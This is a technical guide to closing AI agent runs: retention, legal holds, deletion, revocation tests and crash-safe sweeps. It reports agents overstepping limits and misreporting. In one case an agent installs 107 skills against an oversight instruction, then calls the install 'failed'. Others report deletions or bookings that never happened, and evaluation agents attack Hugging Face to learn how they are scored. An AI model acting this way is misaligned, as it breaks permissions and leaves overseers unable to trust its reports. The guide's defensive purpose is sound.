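Keeping a disk snapshot is reasonable when the setup takes a long time or can't be reproduced, for example because a package is no longer available. A memory snapshot should be kept only for a specific need, such as a long calculation that has not yet written its results to disk, or a crash that nobody can reproduce. The chance that it will be useful later is not specific enough. Snapshots kept as evidence follow the retention rules for audit records.

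Memory is also a poor long-term archive. Modal's memory snapshots, for example, expire after seven days with no way to extend them, and they restore only on the same type of machine. Anything that has to last longer should be written to a file first.

Each snapshot needs an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date from creation. Vercel saves a new snapshot every time a sandbox stops, so its option to keep only the most recent one to ten is also useful. Snapshots still need an expiry date under this limit, because an abandoned sandbox never creates a new snapshot to replace its last one.

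Restoring a snapshot starts a new run, with a new run identifier. A careful restore follows these steps:

1. Start the machine without network access if the platform allows it.
2. Stop old processes and remove schedules that the new task does not need.
3. Read the audit record for everything the agent did outside the sandbox after the snapshot, and include it in the new instructions.
4. Set the permission mode again.
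5. Issue new credentials for this run, and restart any program that still has the old ones in memory.
6. Connect the network and let the agent continue.

The third step would have prevented an honest agent from paying Bob twice. At the fifth step, the old credentials should already fail, because revoking them was part of closing the original run. If they still work, the earlier clean-up missed them. Reactivating revoked credentials to get the machine running quickly would also make them work again in every other copy that contains them.

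### Deleting forks and derived copies

Deleting the original sandbox often leaves copies made from it in place. A fork is a second machine that starts from the first one's state and then runs independently. Daytona's forks include the memory, so they may hold the same secrets as the original. Daytona will not delete a sandbox that still has active forks, so the person cleaning up has to delete the newest forks first and work back to the original.

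There is no such warning with snapshots, because they do not depend on their source. On Daytona and Vercel, deleting a sandbox leaves its snapshots in place, and Vercel keeps charging for their storage. E2B also keeps snapshots after the original sandbox is gone. Deleting a snapshot does not remove its contents from machines already started from it. The harness should therefore record the parent of every sandbox, fork and snapshot, so that one search by run identifier returns all the related ones.

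Some copies come from the platform's own storage system. After a disk has been idle for about two weeks, CodeSandbox moves the working files to an archive and deletes the disk. It tracks the archive with Git and says it has not deleted an archive in four years. A file that the agent removed may therefore still exist in the archive's history. The archive excludes files that Git ignores, so a local database could be lost while an old secret in a source file remains.

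On Modal, a script that checks whether a disk snapshot was deleted only by looking up its identifier could wrongly report that the snapshot still exists. Code can create a reference to a deleted snapshot without raising an error. The error appears only when somebody mounts the snapshot or first uses a sandbox started from it.

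## Setting retention periods and suspending deletion

Anything that remains after the earlier steps needs a deletion date. It also needs a way to suspend deletion, because a lawsuit or an incident can suddenly turn an ordinary log into evidence.

### Choosing a period

A retention period has to cover the longest of three spans: how long someone needs the material for its purpose, any legal minimum, and how long it takes to discover and investigate an incident. Any legal maximum and the harm a leak would do are reasons to keep the period short.

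Operators usually have to estimate the detection time themselves. If a company typically discovered past incidents within 60 days and took another 30 to investigate them, a transcript kept for 30 days would often be deleted before anyone asked for it, while one kept for 90 days would cover most cases. A company with no such history can start from its slowest routine check. If an agent's unwanted purchases would first show up in a quarterly invoice review, the company has to keep the record for longer than a quarter.

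The harm from a leak grows with the period:

`transcripts exposed in one theft = runs per day × retention period in days`

If agents complete 1,000 runs a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets 90,000 transcripts with a 90-day retention period and 30,000 with a 30-day one. Revoking the credentials in the transcripts removes part of the danger, but customers' data and source code remain sensitive.

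If a transcript would be useful for longer than it is safe to keep, the event log has to cover the remaining time. The example schedule below is for an imaginary software company whose agents fix bugs and sometimes handle customer records. It assumes no industry rule applies.

| Remnant | Example period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | 12 months after the run | Covers incidents that surface late and a yearly audit |
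| Full transcript | 90 days after the run | Covers the usual time to detect and investigate |
| Deliverables | As long as the project keeps its code or documents | They are now ordinary company files |
| Scratch files | Deleted when the run is closed | Nobody has named a use for them |
| Snapshots | None by default, 7 days with a named owner and purpose | They may hold secrets, and a fresh sandbox usually replaces them |
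| Backups of any of these | 35 days after the backup was made | Long enough to recover from an accidental deletion |

Another company could defend quite different numbers. What matters is that somebody can give the reason for each one.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a minimum retention period for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. Annex III covers sensitive uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

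Under the Act, a provider puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system at work. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own recruiters is both. The Act covers providers based anywhere if they place a system on the EU market, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

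Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer. Each is responsible only for the logs under its own control. On a hosted platform, both may hold part of the record, so the contract should specify who keeps what. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

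None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Some explanatory sites still give the original date, 2 August 2026. A system that reaches the market before its new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator who replaces the model behind an older hiring agent in 2028 would therefore need to check whether that counts as a significant change.

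Most coding and office agents fall outside these duties. The bug-fixing agent is not used for any of the purposes in Annex III. Under the 2026 regulation, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or automation is also not a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even in the Annex III areas, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not profile people.

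The Act does not make clear whether an agent's whole transcript counts as a log that the operator must keep for six months. It might, because the harness writes the transcript automatically. The purposes in Article 12 suggest that a record of events is enough, and a good event log would provide one. Until a regulator or court settles this, the operator of a high-risk agent takes a legal risk by deleting transcripts after 90 days.

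Besides logs, providers must keep technical documentation. Article 18 requires it to remain available for ten years after the system reaches the market, according to a guide by the vendor Flux Point Studios.

### Data protection and sector rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any agent run that handles personal data within its scope, whether or not the run is high-risk. If the bug-fixing agent opened a file of customer records, the transcript probably contains personal data. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. A hosting company that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor and must help the controller meet those duties.

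Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. The principle does not set a fixed number of days. An operator can explain and test a purpose such as "we investigate complaints for 90 days", but "it might be useful one day" is a weak purpose.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when it is no longer needed or when they withdraw the consent it depended on. The controller normally has one month to respond. Exceptions include data the controller needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

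Sector rules can require much longer periods. Under the EU's investment services directive, MiFID II, firms must keep records of communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. An agent that takes such orders by email would produce these records. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which applies by contract, requires at least 12 months of audit logs for the systems it covers. Both rules depend on the activity being recorded, so an operator who classifies records only as "agent logs" could miss them.

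The law can also require prompt deletion. For example, under Article 26 of the AI Act, if a court or authority refuses permission for certain biometric searches in a criminal investigation, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the linked personal data.

### When an erasure request meets a duty to keep logs

Suppose that in 2028 a rejected applicant asks a company to erase everything its hiring agent recorded about them three months earlier. The AI Act requires the company to keep the agent's logs for at least another three months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to meet a legal obligation. Because each law makes an exception for requirements like the other's, neither settles by itself how much of the record the company must keep.

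The company can avoid most of the conflict by treating the parts of the record differently:

1. Separate identity from event. The log entry says that the agent scored application 7F3K and a recruiter rejected it. A separate table links 7F3K to the applicant's name.
2. Delete content that the log duty does not need, such as the CV and cover letter in the transcript. The log keeps the time, the action and a hash of the deleted text.
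3. Restrict the rest. Recruiters lose access to the link table, and only a named person in the legal or audit team can open it.
4. Delete the link when the log duty ends, unless the company needs it for a legal claim.
5. Record what was erased, when and under which request, without copying the erased data into the new entry.

An auditor could still confirm that the agent scored an application and that a person reviewed the result. But after the second step, nobody could check whether the score was fair, because the CV has been deleted. If the applicant has hinted at a discrimination claim, the company should keep the content under restricted access and tell the applicant why.

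Replacing a name with a code does not make the data anonymous. The GDPR still applies as long as the company can link the code to a person, and a detail such as a rare job title may identify someone even after that link is gone. The company also has to design its logs for this before the request arrives. If names are scattered through every command and message, replacing them means editing thousands of entries and explaining each edit to an auditor.

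For the bug-fixing run, the request would be simpler to handle. The AI Act would not require the company to keep the log, so the company would need its own justification for keeping any personal data in it. It could normally delete the customer's record from the transcript and keep an entry showing that the agent opened the file.

### Legal holds and the OpenAI case

A legal hold suspends scheduled deletion of material that may matter in a dispute. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve begins when an organization can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even without a court order. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence cannot be replaced. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was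 unfavourable to that party.

The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, which began in December 2023, shows how much a legal hold on AI logs can cover. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its output logs. She asked whether the company could segregate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty to keep logs, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

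By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve such data without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed it, from that day on, to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that a user's request or a privacy law would require it to delete. The software developer Simon Willison noted that this included temporary chats and outputs served to paying API customers, which previously had a 30-day retention limit. OpenAI could therefore still hold a copy of the outputs from a company's agents run through that API after the company had deleted all of its own copies.

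District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The parties later agreed to end it, and the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) stopped the general preservation duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains. The ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

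Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deletion. One dispute is limited support for such a broad conclusion, and the European exception was negotiated, so it doesn't show how a judge would have ruled on it. Their practical advice is sound whether or not the conclusion holds. They recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, and recording how much data a hold covers and what it costs, because a company can use those figures to argue for a narrower hold.

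An opponent in litigation can also obtain preserved logs. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million logs, 0.5% of the total, and later proposed to hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. National Law Review reports that Wang rejected the narrower plan and Stein upheld her decision. Wang considered users' privacy adequately protected because the logs were de-identified and a court order limited their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This is one of the risks of keeping transcripts for years without a reason.

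The parties still disagree about what OpenAI preserved. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the order. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Both sides began filing motions for summary judgment the next month, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The compression allegation shows that an opponent may treat unsearchable data as lost, whether or not the court agrees.

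To make a hold workable, an operator of agents specifies the runs, accounts and dates it covers, stops the deletion jobs for those items, tells the people who might delete them by hand, and moves copies to a store with its own access list. The hold also needs an owner to review and end it. Once it ends, anything past its normal deletion date should be deleted promptly.

The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office, in the cases it supervises, order operators to retain data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Operators that don't comply with such an order can be fined.

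### Preserving evidence after an incident

An incident hold often has to start within minutes, before anyone knows what happened. The usual rule in digital forensics is to collect the most short-lived evidence first. For an agent run, that suggests this order:

1. Revoke the run's access from a separate administrator account. If a service erases a key's history along with the key, disable the key first and export the history.
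2. Suspend every automatic clean-up, including sandbox timeouts, snapshot expiry and log deletion at connected systems.
3. Cut the sandbox off from the network but leave it running. Save its memory, process list and open connections.
4. Copy the disk, the transcript and the event log.
5. Export the records of connected systems, starting with those that expire soonest, and ask outside providers to preserve what only they can reach.
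6. Hash the copies, and record who made them and who has opened them since.

The first two steps should happen at the same time if two people are available. If a process is still destroying files, isolating the sandbox comes first.

Investigators lose little by revoking access first, because the token's identifier, permissions and record of past use all remain. They sometimes watch an intruder to learn more, but this is hard to justify when the credential gives access to other people's systems.

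The memory copy will probably contain secrets, so it needs tighter access controls than the rest. It should also have its own review date, since evidence from minor incidents tends to stay in storage long after anyone needs it.

Wiping a message board that agents have used destroys the best account of what they were planning, unless somebody copies it first. Agents built such boards during OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations, and staff wiped the first one. The independent evaluator METR, whose investigation Pogorelec summarizes, concluded that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Network logs could have revealed the traffic, but evidence of the agents' motives had to come from what they wrote.

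### What deletion achieves

"Deleted" can describe several conditions, and each leaves something different behind.

| Action | What still exists | Who could recover the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or archive an item | Everything | Anyone with permission to restore it |
| Delete the live copy | Backups, the provider's other copies and exports | The provider or a backup administrator |
| Let the backups expire | Possibly traces on the storage medium | Someone with physical access and recovery tools |
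| Destroy the encryption key | The encrypted data | Anyone who kept the key or an unencrypted copy |
| Sanitize or destroy the medium | Copies on other media | Nobody, from that medium |

Anthropic says that deleting a hosted session is permanent, meaning that nobody can restore it. A privacy officer would still need to know when the last backup expires, which the contract should state.

Backups lengthen every period in the schedule:

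`last copy gone = retention period + wait for the clean-up job + backup lifetime`

If a company keeps transcripts for 90 days, runs a clean-up job once a day and keeps backups for 35 days, the last copy of a transcript can survive for 126 days. If the company has promised its customers that everything will be deleted within 90 days, it has to limit retention of the live transcript to 54 days.

Restoring a backup can also bring back properly erased data. The operator therefore keeps a list of the identifiers of deleted runs and records outside the backup, and after every restore deletes the listed items again before anyone uses the data. The list should contain only identifiers, or it becomes another copy of the personal data.

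In September 2025, the US standards institute NIST replaced its 2014 advice on wiping storage with Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes the three methods that the guidelines distinguish. Clearing overwrites the storage that users can reach and protects against casual recovery. Purging uses stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. Destroying makes the medium unusable, for example by shredding it.

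The new version puts less weight on the technician's choice of method. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a bulletin announcing it, explains that the focus is now on an organization-wide programme, including how far to trust a vendor's implementation. It refers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for most technical details. This suits people who run agents in the cloud, because they cannot shred a disk they share with other customers and so depend on the provider's programme and whatever proof of it they can obtain.

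Cryptographic erasure, a form of purging, gives operators more control. The operator encrypts each run's transcript with its own key before storing it. When the retention period ends, the operator destroys the key, which makes the encrypted copies in every backup unreadable at once. NIST (2025) has expanded its advice on this method to cover more types of key, how to wipe keys, and when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

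The method fails if anyone still has the key or an unencrypted copy. Keys also need backups, since accidentally losing the key store would make every transcript unrecoverable. If the company in the example keeps key backups for seven days and destroys a run's key on day 90, the transcript becomes unrecoverable on day 97, compared with day 126 without encryption. Encrypting a transcript that has already been backed up leaves the older copies unencrypted.

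A legal hold also has to cover the encryption keys. If it stops the deletion of encrypted transcripts but a separate job keeps destroying expired keys, nobody will be able to read the preserved transcripts.

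## Checking the result, with one run worked through

The closing order ends with a check of every system, because a message such as "deleted" or "revoked" proves only that a program accepted a request. The check should query the system that held the remnant rather than rely on the agent or script that did the clean-up.

### Why a success message is not proof

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes an agent that reported a deletion it had not made. A researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email about a secret password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped the email set-up on its own machine and said that the secret was gone. A search of that machine would not have revealed the problem, but the owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

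An agent can also create records that seem to support its own false claim. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told a user that a flight booking was complete and added both flights to the calendar, although it had never confirmed the booking. Anyone checking the calendar would have found both flights, and only the airline's or booking site's own record could show whether they were booked.

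A service's success code can also be misleading. Espressif's *OAuth token revocation endpoint* describes a revocation address, on a platform for connected devices, that ignores access tokens but still returns a success code. A script that submits the run's access token therefore appears to have worked but hasn't revoked the token.

Even a genuine revocation can take time to reach every server. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted a key in each of ten trials, then kept sending three to five requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without Google accepting any. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another.

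At an acceptance rate of 5%, a single test request with a working key has a 95% chance of being refused. A tester would need 59 refusals in a row to bring the chance of missing a working key below 5%, assuming each request reaches a server at random. Leon's results suggest that requests are not distributed randomly, because acceptance rates differed between machines in the United States, Europe and Asia.

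Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of such a key to take effect. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and its service account keys in about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay but reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so these times may have changed.

Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for such delays in the OAuth revocation standard, which also prohibits programs from using a token after the server has confirmed its revocation. Deliberately testing a revoked token breaks that rule and may set off an alarm, so the service's administrators should know about the test in advance.

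### A test for each kind of remnant

A test is of little use unless it could have failed. A request might be refused because it contains a typing error, and a search might return nothing because the account lacks permission to see anything. To check for such problems, the tester runs the same test on something known to exist, as a control.

| Remnant | Test | Expected result | How a pass can mislead |
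|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Send the same harmless read before and after revocation | Accepted before, refused afterwards with an authentication error | Other servers still accept the credential |
| External session | List the account's sessions at the connected system, then open a private page with a saved copy of the cookie | No session from the run, and a login page | The list omits some kinds of session |
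| Anything the run created | Search for the run identifier in every account and region | The deliverables and nothing else | The item has no label |
| Kept files | Scan them and their version history for secrets, after adding a fake key to a test copy | The fake key and nothing else | The scanner does not recognize the secret's format |
| Deleted snapshot | Try to start a machine from it without network access | "Not found", while another snapshot starts normally | A copy exists under another identifier |
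| Audit record | Recompute the hash chain from the exported copy and compare the last hash with the one in the separate store | The hashes match | The harness never logged an event |

A timeout does not count as a refusal, because the service may be busy. If the deleted snapshot starts, the tester should destroy the machine before its old processes can reach anything. The credential and session tests need a copy of the old token or cookie, and that copy becomes another remnant unless the tester deletes it.

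Searches should use the complete run identifier. Li and colleagues warn against matching fragments of text, because a search for "kill" also finds a tool called "activate_skill". They also recommend counting results with a script, after finding a miscounted cell in their own summary table.

A text search is not enough to test whether an agent can still recall deleted information. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an invented secret, copied its records into a summary and then deleted the original record. A single direct question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that were not given the secret never produced it, which rules out guessing.

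In another experiment, the complete secret no longer appeared anywhere, but its parts did, and the rule for combining them was public. Three models rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the full secret would have found nothing each time. The benchmark's own scoring also missed some leaks, because the scoring program did not read the part of the reply where the model gave the secret.

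The researchers deliberately left the summary in place and used small models, so these rates do not measure how often commercial agents reveal deleted data. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record stopped the recovery, but this required a complete list of which summaries came from which records. An operator can run a similar test by planting an invented project code in a test workspace, deleting it, and then questioning both a new agent in that workspace and an agent that never had access to the code.

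Li and colleagues also inspected files and processes after a task ended and found no data left behind in any of 15 runs. By the method they used for their five-run results, 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of clean runs as low as 80%. They did not examine physical memory, where data can remain after a program exits. Operating systems normally clear memory before giving it to another program, so the remaining data matters mainly if someone can read the machine's raw memory or saves a memory snapshot. They did find fetched web pages in the transcripts, so a clean inspection is evidence only about the places and kinds of data inspected.

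### A clean-up that missed 107 directories

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incomplete clean-up that had appeared finished. In a university research lab, an oversight agent had told the lab's main agent not to install a developer tool. Six hours later, the principal investigator forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The investigator then said "continué", meaning "go on talking", but the main agent treated it as approval.

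Within minutes, the agent had installed 107 skills, overwritten the index that lists them, and installed a package for the whole machine. It then tried an administrator command, which the system blocked, and the investigator told the agent to stop.

| Item | Before | After the incident | After the first clean-up, at 18 hours | After the full review, at 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-wide package | Absent | Installed | Removed | Absent |
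| Skill directories | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| Skill index | 17 original entries | 107 new entries, no original ones | Still corrupted | Rebuilt with the 17 original entries |

The oversight agent found the package during a routine review by listing the packages installed for the whole machine. It removed the package, sent the main agent a correction and added a strict policy on system changes. These steps worked, but the skills and their index were ordinary files, which a package list does not show. The check confirmed that the package was gone but did not show what else had changed.

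The main agent's own account would not have helped. In a message to the oversight agent, it wrote that the installation had "failed" because a program was missing, but only the later steps had failed. The shell log contained the installation command and its output, so anyone reading the log command by command would have had a reason to open the skills folder.

Comparing the files with a list from before the incident would have revealed both problems without anyone guessing where to look. There were 107 extra directories, and the index had lost all its original entries. A weaker check, such as confirming that the index existed and had at least 17 entries, would have missed both. Cuadros and Maiga recommend comparing the file system and checking the integrity of such indexes after every incident.

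This was a single incident in a system with few restrictions. Cuadros built the system and took part in the events. The damage assessment is more reliable than the explanation of why the agent acted as it did, because the assessment rests mainly on logs and file comparisons.

### Runs that crash before anyone closes them

A harness that crashes never reaches its closing steps. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that use the LangGraph framework and run in containers. Of the 22 that create sandboxes or other billable resources, 14 had no reliable way to release them if the process was killed.

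An orderly stop can also end in a kill. By default, the container program Docker kills a program ten seconds after asking it to stop, but LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for work in progress to finish. None of the eight deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could assess on this point allowed enough time.

Cancelling a request can also leave containers behind. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training agents and reports a stress test in which cancelled requests for new pods (small groups of containers) skipped the clean-up code and led to duplicate requests. Of 13,516 pods created, at least 4,181 were surplus and still present near the end of the job. Adding a timeout alone did not solve the problem. The engineers then linked each pod to an owner, so the cluster deletes the pod when its owner disappears, and added a program that cleans up after failed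 processes. A later large production run had no leak, although other conditions had also changed.

After a crash, someone has to establish which actions had already begun. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that saves a record of each intended action before starting it. If there is no record, the action never started. If the action may have started, its outcome stays "unknown" unless the provider can supply a receipt or similar evidence. Crabbox's *Lifecycle and Cleanup* similarly describes a coordinator that saves a reservation for a rented machine before contacting the provider, so a crash between the request and the reply leaves a record to search from.

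None of the remaining safeguards should depend on the harness. A lease ends a machine or credential at a set time unless the harness renews it, and the provider or a separate service has to do the timing. Timeouts at connected systems end abandoned logins and database sessions. A periodic sweep, run by a separate service with its own credentials, then looks for anything that has outlived its run. If the sweep is what enforces the lease, the longest delay is:

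`time from last renewal to deletion = lease length + sweep interval`

With a 15-minute lease and a sweep every five minutes, an abandoned machine lasts at most about 20 minutes after its last renewal, if the deletion succeeds. TanStack similarly calculates that a 30-minute limit with a sweep every 30 minutes can leave a disconnected user's run in place for an hour, so it suggests sweeping every minute.

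### How a sweep can delete live work

A sweep deletes things unattended, and its worst mistakes come from treating missing information as proof that a run is over. TanStack's older documentation gives an example with journals, the files where runs save their output. To identify old journals, a sweep uses the "find" command to list files newer than a cutoff. On some small Linux systems, the command does not support the necessary option, so it prints an error and returns an empty list. A sweep that takes this to mean that no journals are new will delete all of them, including those of live runs. TanStack's function keeps every file whose age it cannot establish.

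Healthy runs can look abandoned in other ways. A new run creates its journal shortly before its database record, so the journal briefly seems to belong to no run. TanStack waits an hour by default before deleting such a journal. It also keeps the journals of runs that are waiting for a person's approval.

To see whether a run has finished, the sweep checks the journal for a line recording the agent's exit. Restarting the run for a few seconds to find out is dangerous, because in TanStack's system this marks the run as ended and closes its log.

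The time limit for abandoned runs has to allow for the slowest normal tasks. TanStack recommends basing it on the time within which 99% of tasks finish. It considers a 30-minute limit tight and an hour safe for an agent that can take 20 minutes.

A user may also return to a run just as the sweep is about to end it, so the sweep locks the run before acting and skips it if another server already holds the lock. TanStack warns that a lock kept in one server's memory cannot coordinate several servers. The sweep should also confirm which provider a sandbox belongs to, since an identifier from one provider could match an unrelated sandbox at another.

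Caution creates a smaller problem, because a sweep that keeps everything doubtful will miss some leaks. The sweep can also lose track of a sandbox, because TanStack's function deletes its record of the sandbox's location even if the provider fails to destroy it. The sandbox may then keep costing money. A second check should therefore start from the provider's list of sandboxes and look for any without a live run. A new sweep is best run in report-only mode for a week or so, until people have confirmed that everything on its list is abandoned.

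### One run from start to finish

In this invented example, a company's coding agent changes how an online shop exports invoices. The run lasts from 14:00 to 14:40 UTC on Thursday 12 November 2026. The harness puts the run's identifier, "run-7c41e9", in the names of the branch, the machine and the cloud role session. Before the run, the harness saves lists of the keys, machines and scheduled jobs in the company's cloud account.

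The agent has a repository token and a cloud role session, both valid until 15:00. It is logged in to the ticket system through a hosted browser, and it connects to a test database with a temporary login. At 14:40 the harness confirms that all processes have stopped, exports the record, and then pauses the virtual machine. In the table, leftover access runs from 14:40 until the system that was accepting requests consistently refuses them.

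| Date and time of closure | Remnant | Owner | Action | Leftover access in minutes | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 14:44 | Audit record | Platform team | Export it and send the last hash to a separate store | None | The recomputed chain ends in the stored hash |
| 12 Nov, 14:46 | Database connection | Database team | End the session from the server and delete the temporary login | 6 | The server lists no session, and the old password fails |
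| 12 Nov, 14:48 | Browser login | Support team, which holds the account | Log out and delete the browser profile | 8 | A saved copy of the cookie leads to the login page |
| 12 Nov, 14:50 | Repository token | Engineering team | Revoke it | 10 | A read that worked at 14:49 fails from 14:50, and still fails at 15:20 |
| 12 Nov, 14:53 | Cloud role session | Cloud team | Deny all sessions issued before 14:51 | 13 | Accepted at 14:52, refused from 14:53 |
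| 12 Nov, 15:05 | Paused virtual machine | Platform team | Delete it and its snapshot | 13, through tokens in its memory | Restoring it fails with "not found", while another snapshot starts |
| 13 Nov, 09:08 | Cloud access key, forgotten on 12 November | Cloud team | Disable it, export its history, then delete it | 1,108 | Accepted at 09:07, refused from 09:08 |

One test is not enough, as the cloud role shows. A request still succeeded a minute after the administrator denied the session at 14:51. The copies of tokens in the virtual machine's memory had stopped working by 14:53, although the machine existed until 15:05.

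At 15:10 on Thursday, the run appeared closed. Every item on the list had passed its test, the secret scan of the pull request found only the fake key in its test copy, and a search for "run-7c41e9" returned only the branch and the pull request. But during the run the agent had uploaded sample invoices with a script called "seed_test_data.sh", which had also created a permanent access key for a storage account that did not include the run identifier. The harness's log showed only the script's name and a successful exit, and denying the role session did not disable a key the session had already created.

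The company's daily sweep found the key at 09:00 on Friday by comparing the current list of keys with the one from before the run. The sweep reported the key without deleting it, since a person could have created it for another purpose. The cloud provider's log showed that a role session with "run-7c41e9" in its name had created the key at 14:22 on Thursday, and that nobody had used the key since 14:31. An administrator disabled it at 09:06, and requests with it began to fail two minutes later.

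The repository token and the role session would have expired at 15:00, 20 minutes after the run, even if nobody had revoked them. Revoking them ended their access 10 and 7 minutes earlier, respectively. The forgotten key had no expiry date and stayed usable for more than 18 hours, so the comparison with the earlier list did far more to limit leftover access than the two revocations. If that comparison had been part of Thursday's checks at 15:10, the key's leftover access would have lasted a little over half an hour.

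The team therefore moves the comparison into the closing procedure and removes the role's permission to create keys. Other runs have used the same script, so the team also checks the storage account for keys those runs left behind.
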